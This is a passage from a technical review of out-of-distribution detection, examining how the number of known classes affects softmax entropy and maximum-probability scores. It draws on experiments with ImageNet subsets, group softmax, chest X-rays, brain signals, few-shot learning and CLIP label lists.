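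In a space of two features, K class directions can be spaced evenly around a circle. If a known input's features point exactly along one of them, the feature strength needed for that class's logit to exceed its neighbours' by 5 is 5 with four classes, 26 with ten and more than 2,500 with 100. As the classes crowd together, a network that can't produce such strong features will give neighbouring classes similar probabilities, even on known inputs.

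In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, the crowding is much milder. Two random directions among 512 features typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so thousands of classes can be almost at right angles to one another. Networks also learn to spread their classes apart. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) found that networks with far more classes than features, as in language models and face recognition, tend to arrange their classes so that the smallest margin between any class and the rest is as large as possible.

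*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* found that the class weight vectors in trained networks had similar lengths and pointed in nearly evenly spaced directions. With more classes, however, the vectors for related classes, such as breeds of dog, pointed in somewhat similar directions, so the logits of these classes tend to rise and fall together.

### Confidence far from the training data

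In many networks, confidence can also keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

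As all the values of an input are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising logit exceeds the others by a growing margin and the probability of its class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes have the same rates in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

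The number of classes, K, doesn't affect this limit. The winning class's lead grows in proportion to the scaling factor, while the lead needed for a given confidence grows only with log K. If the winning class gained one unit of lead over every rival per unit of scaling, it would reach a probability of 0.9 at 2.2 units of scaling with two classes and at 9.1 with 1,000.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For two other ten-class networks, the median factors were 1.5 (trained on handwritten digits) and 28.1 (trained on house numbers), so the training data made more difference than the number of classes.

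Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values can't exceed a maximum. But when Hein and colleagues cut the values back to the valid range, all four networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the noise images. Rescaling the logits by a constant doesn't solve the problem. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, avoid this problem by giving almost equal probabilities to all classes far from their training data.

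How much this matters depends on the unknown inputs a detector receives. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* argues that magnified inputs are a poor model of unfamiliar images, which tend to produce weaker features, not stronger ones. To test this, the paper reports an experiment in which a network trained on 9 × 9-pixel black-and-white digits received about 100 million random patterns. The patterns given the highest confidence all had some features of digits. However, random patterns are only one kind of unknown input, and the saturated noise images show that strong features can occur within the valid range.

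### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Entropy measures how unsure a classifier is about which known label to choose, whereas a detector is supposed to decide whether the input belongs to any known class. They argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this mismatch.

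Softmax entropy can be low for an unknown class and high for a known one. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog matches the features it uses to recognise trucks. Its training didn't require it to learn how dogs differ from vehicles. An image from a known class can also be ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several labelled objects, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with images from unknown classes, the logit-based scores separated them with an AUROC of only about 60%.

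Their results on ordinary test images were also poor, with logit-based scores, including entropy, averaging an FPR95 of over 60% across 14 networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To find out how much of the error any score could avoid, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unknown images. A real detector never has the unknown images to train on. Even with the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on unknown classes similar to the known ones.

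Entropy does contain information about unknown classes, even though the network wasn't trained to detect them. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* points out that AUROC would be 50% if entropy contained no such information, but published results for softmax scores on common image tests range from 75% to 99%. More elaborate methods typically add only one to five points. According to the paper, a deep network keeps the features that distinguish its classes and discards the rest, so an input that belongs to none of them usually yields weak features or unfamiliar combinations. When the classes are well spaced, such features lead to small margins and therefore to higher entropy.

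The same paper estimated how much detection error comes from softmax and how much comes from overlap between the features of known and unknown inputs. Each network was trained on one of five image collections and tested with the other four as unknown inputs. Entropy reached an average AUROC of 88.4%, while a score based on the density of the features reached 92.6%, which suggests that softmax accounts for about four points of the error. The paper attributes the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to overlap. For the 100-class collection, it attributes 2.0 points to softmax and 17.5 to overlap. With networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then adapted to other collections, entropy averaged 99.5%.

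These findings conflict less than they seem to. The high scores come from tests that drew unknown inputs from unrelated datasets and included few ambiguous known inputs, while Li and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from near unknowns and ambiguous photographs. Both papers identify overlapping features, or feature collapse, as a major cause of failure. The reply therefore supports entropy as a useful signal for far unknowns but gives little reason to trust it for near ones.

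Some reported failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted a class from the training data as unknown. Correcting this mistake raised AUROC from 33% to 91%. The paper still found, as Li and colleagues did, that the features contain information a detector can't extract without examples of unknown inputs.

Adding classes can improve detection, which is consistent with the wrong-question argument. A network that has to separate dogs and horses as well as cars and trucks must learn features of animals, which makes it less likely to mistake a fox for a vehicle. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training over many classes generally improves detection, although it doesn't remove the underlying problem. This benefit comes from the learned features rather than the longer list of labels. A longer list also makes a photograph of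 a known class more likely to fit several labels, and its entropy is then high even though its class isn't new.

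## Experiments that vary the number of known classes

According to the theory, extra classes can help or hurt detection, depending on the features a network learns and how closely the classes resemble each other. A direct test is to change K and measure detection on the same unknown inputs. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) ran this test with photographs and found that detection became much worse as K grew.

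### From 50 to 1,000 classes of photograph

Huang and Li picked 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random and trained a ResNetv2-101, a standard image classifier, on 700 images of each. They repeated this with 200 classes, 300 and so on up to all 1,000. They scored each input by its maximum softmax probability. The unknown inputs came from four collections: 10,000 photographs of plants from iNaturalist, 10,000 nature scenes from each of SUN and Places, and 5,640 images of textures. For the first three, Huang and Li chose categories they judged absent from ImageNet.

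The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 known classes to 76.94% with 1,000, at which point the detector accepted about three quarters of the unknown images. On the iNaturalist plants alone, FPR95 rose from 21.02% to 63.36%.

In this series the total number of training images grew with K. Huang and Li also ran a series with a fixed total of 35,000 images, which gives 700 per class at 50 classes and 35 at 1,000. In that series, FPR95 rose by 56.74 points on the plants and from 14.45% to 88.02% on Places. Too few images per class therefore makes the decline worse, but it can't explain the decline in the first series. Training on all of ImageNet, which has more than 700 images per class, gave nearly the same average FPR95 at 1,000 classes (76.96%) as the first series.

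These figures contradict the claim that more classes make unknown inputs easier to separate from known ones. The unknown images may still have received less confident predictions, as they did in Hendrycks and Gimpel's comparison of ten and 100 image classes.

Huang and Li used feature extractors that Google had already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and in their main experiments they retrained only the last layer. The 50-class classifier apparently had the same features as the 1,000-class one. If so, the experiment measures the effect of a longer list of labels, but not the effect of better features, which are the main benefit that extra classes could bring.

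### Group softmax

Huang and Li proposed reducing the decline with an output layer that divides the known classes into groups of related classes and applies a separate softmax to each. For ImageNet they used eight groups: animals, artifacts, plants, fungi, persons, natural objects, geological formations and a miscellaneous group.

Each group also gets an extra output called "others". For a training photograph of a dog, the correct label is the breed in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. Every training image is therefore an example of "others" for seven groups, so the method needs no images of unknown classes.

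The detector scores a new image by its lowest "others" probability across the groups, which Huang and Li call the Minimum Others Score (MOS). A dog from a known class should get a low "others" probability in the animal group, so its score is low. A truck shown to a classifier of plants and marine animals should get a high "others" probability in both groups, so its score is high and the detector flags it as unknown.

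On the iNaturalist plants, the FPR95 of this score rose by only 4.76 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, compared with 42.34 for maximum probability. The network's features therefore still contained much of the information needed to recognise the plants as unknown, but the ordinary softmax score did not use it. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because at 1,000 classes the two output layers had almost equal accuracy (75.16% with groups and 75.20% without), while their average FPR95 was 39.97% with groups and 76.96% without.

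One likely reason is the way softmax divides probability among similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a dog of a known breed gets a probability of 0.3 for each of three breeds and 0.1 for "others". Its maximum probability is only 0.3 and its entropy is 1.31 nats, so both scores make it look unfamiliar. The "others" score is 0.1 because it depends on the total probability of the animal classes, not on how that total is divided among them.

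A shorter softmax isn't enough to produce the gain. Huang and Li varied the number of groups and the way they formed them, always with 1,000 known classes:

| Groups | Average classes per group | FPR95, related classes together | FPR95, classes clustered by features | FPR95, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 66.4% |
| 8 | 125 | 40.0% | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| 36 | 28 | 42.3% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
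| 225 | 4.4 | 67.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| 789 | 1.3 | 81.4% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

Eight random groups have outputs about as short as eight groups of related classes, but their FPR95 is 28 points higher. Two groups with about 500 classes each still do far better than the ordinary softmax. With 789 groups, the advantage disappears. Most groups then contain a single class, and an unknown image is accepted as known if any one of the 789 groups wrongly classifies it as a member. For groups of related classes, Huang and Li suggest another cause, which is that the groups become very unequal in size as their number grows.

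The comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping, because MOS also changes the training and the score. MOS itself also declined substantially in one case. Its FPR95 on Places rose by 38.73 points as K increased with the total number of training images fixed. Some of the harm from a larger K therefore remains after grouping, at least when each class has few images.

### Other changes that come with more classes

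Adding known classes usually also lowers accuracy, makes the distinctions between classes finer, increases the number of known classes that resemble the unknown inputs, and spreads softmax probability over more outputs. Huang and Li's experiment combines all of these changes.

Lower accuracy directly affects FPR95. With 1,000 classes, the ordinary classifier labelled about 75% of known images correctly. To accept 95% of all known images, the detector must accept at least 80% of the ones the classifier mislabelled. Classifiers tend to have low confidence in their mistakes, so the threshold has to be lenient, and many unknown images are accepted too. If the classifier were 95% accurate, the detector could in principle reject every mislabelled image and still accept 95% of known images.

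*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) separates out this effect by computing one AUROC for correctly classified known images and another for misclassified ones. It compares training methods on a single type of network, because a network's design and size can affect both accuracy and detection. Huang and Li didn't compute separate AUROCs, but they found that larger feature extractors improved both accuracy and overall detection with K fixed at 1,000, so the two can change together even when K doesn't.

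Finer distinctions between classes can matter a lot even when K stays the same. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, trained two classifiers from scratch, each with 100 classes. One had a separate class for each of 100 dog breeds. The other put all those breeds into one class and had 99 classes of other objects. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability.

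| Unknown inputs | One dog class and 99 other classes | 100 dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects from 20 other non-dog classes | 81.1% | 95.2% |
| Dogs from 26 other breeds | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The classifier with one dog class could hardly distinguish new breeds from those in its training data, because its training didn't require it to distinguish breeds. The breed classifier did better on both tests, by 14 and 23 points, with the same K. It detected non-dog objects easily, probably because they had none of the features it used to identify a breed.

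Long and colleagues also merged ImageNet's labels into broader parent categories, which reduced the number of classes but kept the images the same. Detection generally got worse. This trend is the opposite of Huang and Li's, but the two experiments add classes in different ways. Going from 50 random classes to 1,000 adds new kinds of object, whereas splitting a parent category makes the network learn details of objects that were already in its training data.

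Their explanation starts from a linear classifier. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that training removes the classifier's response to every direction in which the centres of the known classes don't differ. The centres of K known classes can differ in at most K − 1 independent directions, so a classifier trained on two classes is sensitive to only one direction. If an unknown class differs from a known class only in the other directions, the classifier produces the same distribution of outputs for both.

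One experiment used artificial data with four known classes that differed in only two of four dimensions. When the unknown class was shifted only in the other two dimensions, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 50% to 52%. When the shift was in one of the dimensions that separated the known classes, AUROC was 78% to 80%. Adding a known class can therefore help if it differs from the existing ones in a new direction, which a class that lies between them may not do.

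What the labels distinguish can matter more than a large difference in K. Long and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures in several styles, such as paintings and photographs, one to recognize 300 kinds of object and the other to recognize five styles. The object classifier was better at detecting pictures of new objects, with an AUROC of 75.1% against 51.4% for the style classifier. But the style classifier was better at detecting pictures in a new style, quick line drawings, with 94.8% against 80.4%.

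Adding known classes at random also increases their resemblance to the unknown classes. If ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look like a particular unknown plant, a random set of 50 classes has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. That chance falls to 11% for 200 classes and 0.1% for 500, and the full set contains all ten. Adding classes therefore changes the same plant photographs from mostly far unknowns to nearer ones.

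Some supposedly unknown images contain a known object. Huang and Li's scene categories include hayfields and skies, and Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, point out that hay is an ImageNet class and that photographs of the sky can contain airplanes. If the classifier confidently recognises the hay, this counts as an error. A random set of 50 classes includes hay only 5% of the time, so such errors should become more common as K grows.

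*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) indicates how much stray known objects matter by comparing complete test sets with samples from which researchers had removed every image containing an ImageNet object. After cleaning, the lowest FPR95 of any detector fell from 48.2% to 35.7% on a test set called IN1k-OOD, but only from 1.2% to 0.5% on 10,000 iNaturalist plant photographs. Stray known objects are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 42-point rise on the plants, though they may have contributed more to the rises on the scenes.

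The effect of spreading probability over more classes is harder to isolate. Spreading alone need not change how the inputs rank by score. Detection gets worse when the model loses more confidence on known images than on unknown ones, for example because it now divides a known image's probability among several similar classes. The results from group softmax are consistent with this, since its score does not depend on how probability is divided within a group.

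### Why the result bears on entropy

Huang and Li measured maximum softmax probability, not entropy. With 1,000 classes, outputs with the same maximum probability can have very different entropies. If the maximum is 0.4, entropy is lowest, at 1.05 nats, when two other classes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. It is highest, at 4.82 nats, when the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over the other 999 classes.

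For confident outputs, the top probability and the entropy are closely related. A top probability of 0.95 limits the entropy to between 0.20 and 0.54 nats, out of a maximum of 6.91. An unknown image with such an output therefore looks known by either score.

Direct comparisons of the two scores also suggest that entropy would have declined, though by an unknown amount. Macêdo and colleagues found that entropy detected unknown inputs better than maximum probability on the same ordinary networks, but that changing the training mattered considerably more than changing the score. Uehara and colleagues found almost no difference between the two scores with 1,000 known classes. Entropy would need a 60-point advantage there to keep its FPR95 at 17% while that of maximum probability rose to 77%.

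### A newer experiment with the opposite result

A short search found no newer experiment that varies the number of known classes and measures plain softmax entropy. The closest is by Krumpl and colleagues, who photographed small objects, mostly foods, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on four tasks and tested 22 detectors, including maximum softmax probability and GEN, a generalised form of entropy with adjustable settings.

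| Task | Known classes | Training images | Accuracy (ResNet18) | Other food classes used as near unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almonds | 7 | 9,400 | 95.5% | 380 |
| Wheat varieties | 12 | 83,200 | 94.7% | 375 |
| Seeds and kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 96.4% | 358 |
| Undamaged foods | 324 | 291,600 | 94.3% | 63 |

Overall detection improved as K grew. Krumpl and colleagues note the contrast with Huang and Li and suggest that the uniform backgrounds in their images and the many fine-grained classes helped. Another difference is that accuracy hardly changed between the tasks, so a larger K didn't force the detector to accept many more misclassified images. Krumpl and colleagues also trained their main networks from scratch on each task, so extra classes could improve the features.

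But other things changed along with K here too. The largest task had 31 times as many training images as the smallest. The near unknowns changed from almost every other food to a set made up largely of damaged or substandard items and nut shells, while the non-food objects, unrelated photographs and artificial images stayed the same. The experiment shows that detection can improve alongside a large increase in K, but it doesn't show that the longer output caused the improvement.

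Better features can produce a similar gain without adding classes. For a small ConvNeXt network on the seven-class almond task, pre-training on ImageNet raised the AUROC of maximum probability on near unknowns from 73% to 88%. A practitioner with few known classes may therefore gain more from pre-training than from adding labels.

Results from other kinds of data are also mixed. *Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* (2025) reports that its method, which doesn't use an entropy threshold, became more reliable with more known classes. In *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), which studies brain-signal classification, going from two known classes to three had inconsistent effects across datasets.

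### Discovering new classes

More known classes helped more consistently in a related task called novel class discovery, in which a program sorts unlabelled images into new classes. In *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?*, Sarkar, Kim and Sun (2025) further trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on a set of known classes. They then used the network to extract features from images of new classes, and grouped the images by these features with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. To measure accuracy, they labelled each cluster with the most common true class among its images and counted the images that matched.

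Most of the images were simple computer-generated shapes, whose classes differed in a single property such as position or orientation. Accuracy generally rose with the number of known classes. In one test with 12 new classes of orientation, it rose from 26% with two known classes to 81% with 12. The gains were largest when few classes were known and then levelled off, except when the classes were intermediate shapes between a square and a circle, which were harder to learn. Accuracy also generally rose with photographs of 200 bird species, but the results were noisier.

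For the artificial shapes, new classes that fell between known ones were easier to discover than those outside the range of the known classes. For birds, Sarkar and colleagues found no consistent difference between new species from the same families as the known ones and new species from other families or orders.

Clustering new classes is a different task from flagging them. In novel class discovery, the program already knows that every unlabelled image belongs to a new class, and in these experiments it also knew how many new classes there were. It never had to decide whether an image was known or unknown. (In a variant that mixed known and new classes, more known classes also helped, but the program still grouped images by their features and used no confidence score.)

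A network can do well at discovering new classes and badly at detecting that they are unknown, or the reverse. If its features place foxes and badgers in two separate clusters, k-means can discover both classes, but the last layer may still confidently label every fox and badger "dog", with entropy close to zero. High entropy on all these images would flag them as unknown without showing which were foxes. The findings of Sarkar and colleagues support the view that training on more classes can improve a network's features, but they don't show whether this improvement makes softmax entropy a better detector of unknown classes.

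## Experiments and examples with two to ten known classes

If a classifier is less likely to be confident by accident when it has more known classes, then a classifier with two known classes is the most likely to be. The two-class case is also simple enough to work out exactly.

### Why two classes are the hardest case

With two known classes, the softmax output depends only on d, the difference between the two logits. The larger probability is 1/(1 + exp(−|d|)), and the entropy is

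H = log(1 + exp(−|d|)) + |d| / (1 + exp(|d|))

With two classes, as the logit difference |d| grows from zero, the larger probability rises steadily from 0.5 and the entropy falls from 0.69 nats. Maximum softmax probability and entropy therefore rank inputs identically, so any AUROC or FPR95 for one also holds for the other. Half of the maximum entropy, the cut-off that Saito and colleagues use, corresponds to a top probability of 0.89 and a logit difference of 2.09.

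With two known classes, an input has high softmax entropy only if its two logits are nearly equal, which means that it lies near the decision boundary. If an unknown input resembles one of the known classes, only one other class may take some of the probability, compared with nine others when there are ten known classes.

### Confident labels for improbable inputs

Morteza and Li illustrate the problem with a single feature, x. The two known classes follow bell curves centred on 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal classifier has a logit difference of 4x.

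| Input x | Logit difference | Larger probability | Entropy (nats) | Density of known inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.9999999 | 0.000002 | 0.027 |
| 6 | 24 | almost exactly 1 | 0.000000001 | 0.00007 |

Only about 2% of known inputs are above 4 or below −4, yet the classifier labels inputs in those ranges with near certainty. Known inputs are twice as dense at 0 as at 4, but entropy is highest at 0, so the detector rates 0 as the most novel point. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it flags only inputs between −0.55 and 0.55 as unknown.

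How well entropy works therefore depends on where the unknown inputs fall. If they form a similar bell curve centred on 0, the AUROC is about 86%. If the curve is centred on 6, the AUROC is 0.2%, far worse than guessing, because almost every unknown input gets a more confident label than a typical known one. A score based on the density of known inputs would reach over 99% in the second case. The classifier is already ideal for its two classes, so better training on them would not help.

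### A worked example with two features

The geometric model from the discussion of large K also has an exact solution for two classes. Let the class centres be (3, 0) and (0, 3). As before, unknown inputs are centred on the origin, and every cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

The ideal logits are 3x₁ and 3x₂, so d = 3(x₁ − x₂). The difference between the two independent features has a variance of 2, so d has a variance of 3² × 2 = 18 and a standard deviation of 4.24. The mean of d is 9 for one known class, −9 for the other and 0 for unknown inputs.

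The top probability is at least 0.9 when |d| is at least log 9, or 2.20. For a known input, where d has a mean of 9, d exceeds 2.20 with probability 94.6% and falls below −2.20 with probability 0.4%. The detector therefore accepts 95% of known inputs, including a few that the classifier labels wrongly. For an unknown input, d has a 30% chance of exceeding 2.20 and a 30% chance of falling below −2.20, so the detector accepts 60% of unknown inputs.

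To find the AUROC, let k be the logit difference of a random known input and u that of a random unknown one. Entropy puts them in the right order if |u| < |k|, which is the same as

(k − u)(k + u) > 0

Both factors have a mean of 9 and a variance of 18 + 18 = 36, and they are independent because k and u have equal variances. Each factor is positive with probability 0.933, the chance that a bell-curve variable lies above a point 1.5 standard deviations below its mean. The product is positive if the factors have the same sign:

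AUROC = 0.933² + 0.067² = 0.875

By symmetry, the answer is the same for the other known class. The classifier is right 98% of the time, so an accurate classifier can still be a mediocre detector of unknown classes.

Moving the class centres further from the origin makes the classes more distinct from each other and from the unknown inputs:

| Distance of centres from origin | Classifier accuracy | Known inputs accepted at 0.9 | Unknown inputs accepted at 0.9 | AUROC | FPR95 |
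|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 75% | 44% | 73% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 60% | 87.5% | 61% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 76% | 99% | 6% |

At a distance of 5, three quarters of unknown inputs get a confident label, more than at the smaller distances, but the AUROC is 99%. Larger distances scale up all the logits, so fewer unknown inputs have a logit difference below 2.20, which corresponds to a top probability of 0.9. The logit differences of known inputs grow faster, however. With few classes, unknown inputs can easily get confident labels by accident, but entropy can still detect them if the features separate them well enough from known inputs. The threshold must then be much stricter than 0.9, in this case a top probability of 0.999998, or a logit difference of about 13.

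Softmax also discards useful information in this example. The sum of the two logits averages 9 for known inputs and 0 for unknown ones. At a distance of 3, this sum alone gives an AUROC of 93%. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs, it would accept 32% of unknown ones, compared with 61% for softmax entropy.

The example favours entropy in one respect, because its unknown inputs lie midway between the classes as measured by d. If an unknown class differed from a known one only in a feature that the classifier ignores, the AUROC would be 50%, much as in Long and colleagues' test with artificial data.

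### Chest X-rays with two known conditions

Medical classifiers often have only two classes. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays and then tested them on X-rays of other conditions. They scored each image by its maximum softmax probability, which, with two classes, gives the same ranking of images by uncertainty as entropy.

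| Known conditions | Unknown conditions | Accuracy on known conditions | AUROC | AUROC after altering the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, collapsed lung | Fractures | 89% | 67.8% | 84.1% |
| Lung opacity, fluid around the lungs | Fractures, pneumonia | 76% | 45.8% | 86.2% |

In the second test, the unknown conditions got slightly more confident labels than the known ones. The same score reached 93.9% when a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 was used to detect house numbers. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of K, because house numbers look nothing like the CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas all the X-rays show chests.

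The last column gives the results of ODIN, an existing method that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. It then runs the classifier again and uses the new top probability as the score. The method assumes that the change raises confidence more for known inputs than for unknown ones. ODIN also divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, but with two classes this can't change the ranking in theory, since it only rescales d. In the test with fractures alone, the temperature on its own left the AUROC at exactly 67.8%. (In the other test, it went from 45.8% to 44.4%, which may reflect rounding or a separate training run.)

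The improvement therefore comes from altering the image. The altered images still pass through a two-class softmax, so entropy would rank them as well as top probability does. Two outputs were enough for an AUROC above 84%, even though the classifier's ordinary outputs separated the same images badly. In the test with fractures, Berger and colleagues found that the classifier was highly confident about all the altered images, and small differences in confidence produced the good ranking. They point out that a usable threshold would then require a temperature that spreads the scores out.

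Unknown classes that resemble the known ones can evidently be as hard to detect with ten known classes as with two. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on ten chest X-ray findings and evaluated a range of detectors with four others, calibrating each detector on one of the four and testing it on the remaining three. No detector was significantly more accurate than guessing across all the repeated trials, although many worked adequately on images unrelated to chest X-rays.

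### Two or three classes of brain signal

*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* provides a more direct comparison, using electrical signals recorded from the scalp while people imagine or perform movements. Brain–computer interfaces classify such signals to control a device, so an unfamiliar movement could trigger the wrong command.

Each of the study's three datasets has four classes. The researchers set one class aside as unknown and trained a separate small network for each person on two or three of the others. They repeated this with every class as the unknown and tested seven detectors, two of which are shown in the table. They call one "Softmax" without specifying whether it uses entropy or maximum probability. The choice makes no difference with two known classes but can with three. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network 50 times with random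 units switched off and takes the entropy of the average output.

| Dataset | Classes | Median AUROC with three known classes, softmax | Median AUROC with three known classes, dropout | p-value for two against three, softmax | p-value for two against three, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNCI2014 (9 people) | Imagined movement of left hand, right hand, feet, tongue | 54.7% | 59.7% | 0.081 | 0.47 |
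| Schirrmeister2017 (12 people) | Actual movement of left hand, right hand, feet; rest | 54.5% | 73.7% | 0.0036 | 0.34 |
| Stieger2021 (62 people) | Imagined movement of left hand, right hand, both hands; rest | 66.5% | 67.9% | 0.035 | 0.0013 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the number of known classes had no effect. Seven detectors and three datasets gave 21 comparisons, so the researchers called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.0024.

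Four comparisons showed significant differences, but not all in the same direction. On Stieger2021, dropout, an ensemble of five networks, and the energy score (which uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits) worked better with three known classes. On Schirrmeister2017, the energy score worked better with two. No detector showed a significant difference on BNCI2014, and the softmax score showed none on any dataset. The Mann–Whitney test used for these comparisons treats all results as independent, but each person contributed several, so the significant differences are less certain than their p-values suggest.

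The results may be mixed because removing a class also makes the remaining task easier. The softmax score detected the unknown class better for people whose known movements the network classified well, with rank correlations of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.77 on the three datasets. An easier task could therefore offset the protection lost by removing a class. But the relationship wasn't reliable for individuals. For some, the network separated the known classes with an AUROC of 95% but detected the unknown class worse than guessing.

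Detection also depended on which class was unknown. On Stieger2021, rest and two-handed movement were easier to detect than movement of either hand alone. Signals for two-handed movement may share features with those for each hand, which would put them near the boundary between the left-hand and right-hand classes, where entropy is high.

### Two to eight classes from CIFAR-10

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, varied K over a wider range by training on two, four, six or eight randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes. The paper's detector compresses a classifier's features into one number per known class, turns these into softmax probabilities, and tries to reconstruct the original values at each step. Large reconstruction errors suggest an unknown input. The largest softmax probability is also one of three factors in the final score, but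 the detector does not use entropy.

Because the compressed form has only as many numbers as there are known classes, a small K might leave too little information for reconstruction. Zhou reports convincing results "until the one of 2 classes", which could mean either that the method still worked with two classes or that it failed there. Zhou gives the results only as a graph. Zhou also suggests that fewer classes might help this method, because the features vary less and so are easier to reconstruct, and because it is easier to tell whether an input's compressed form resembles that of a known input. Neither reason applies to plain entropy, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether having fewer classes helps or hurts it.

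### Five or ten classes with very few examples

Tests of few-shot learning usually have five known classes, each with only a few labelled examples, often one or five. The review *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (2024), for instance, describes tests with five known and five unknown classes, newly drawn for each test. Liu, Kang and colleagues also tried ten known classes in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* (2020), keeping the unknown part of the test the same.

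Their classifier averages the features of each class's labelled examples to form a prototype. It uses the negative distances from a new image to the prototypes as logits, so a closer class gets a higher probability. The full method also trains the network to give high entropy to images from classes left out of each training round. The table shows results with one labelled photograph per class.

| Method | Accuracy, five known classes | Accuracy, ten known classes | AUROC, five known classes | AUROC, ten known classes |
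|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prototypes | 56.3% | 39.6% | 58.9% | 71.3% |
| Full method | 58.3% | 41.9% | 61.7% | 75.0% |

AUROC rose by 12 to 13 points while accuracy fell by more than 16, although detection usually gets worse as accuracy falls. The basic version improved almost as much as the full one, so training for high entropy doesn't explain the gain. Among the tests with few classes, this result is the clearest support for the argument.

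The experiment by Liu and colleagues is still not a clean test of softmax entropy. They describe rejecting an image when its largest class probability is low, but also when it is far from the closest prototype. A distance score would keep information that softmax discards. The classifier may also have learned different features when it trained with ten classes at a time.

With K fixed at five, other changes had effects of a similar size. Giving the full method five labelled photographs per class instead of one raised its AUROC from 61.7% to 69.9%. *Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (2022) compares about ten methods on the same collection of photographs, and their AUROC with one example per class ranged from 51.8% to 71.4%. In another test by Liu and colleagues, with six known CIFAR-10 classes, replacing a small network with a larger one raised the AUROC of an ordinary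 softmax classifier from 67.7% to 78.9%.

Kozerawski and Turk (2021), in *One-Class Meta-Learning*, also varied the number of known classes, but they always used an equal number of unknown ones. The threshold in Liu and colleagues' method came from training with five classes and one example of each. Kozerawski and Turk found that with some other numbers of classes, the method rejected every test image as unknown.

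Kozerawski and Turk also considered a single known class. Softmax then always gives that class a probability of 1, so the entropy is always 0 and can't be used to detect unknown classes. They instead built a separate detector for each known class, which decides only whether an image belongs to that class. With one example per class, this method's AUROC on photographs of birds was 80% with one known class and 65% with five. On a larger collection of varied objects, the figures were 80% and 66%.

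Unlike softmax outputs, the separate detectors' outputs don't have to sum to one. Each added detector is another chance to accept an unknown image by mistake, as with Huang and Li's 789 groups.

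## Experiments that add labels to a fixed model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers retrained at least part of the network for each number of classes, so other things changed along with K. Vision-language models avoid this problem. They can score an image against any list of label texts, so a researcher can add labels without retraining.

### A softmax over label texts

CLIP is a vision-language model trained on a very large collection of images paired with text. One part turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector of the same length. The similarity between an image and a label is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Dividing the cosines by a constant, the temperature τ, gives the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. Adding a label adds one logit and leaves the others unchanged.

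The temperature matters because the cosines lie close together. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives typical values of about 0.3 for a label that fits and 0.1 for one that doesn't. With τ = 1, a label that fits would get a probability of only 0.12% against 999 that don't. With τ = 0.01, the paper's value, its logit is 20 above the rest and its probability is almost 1.

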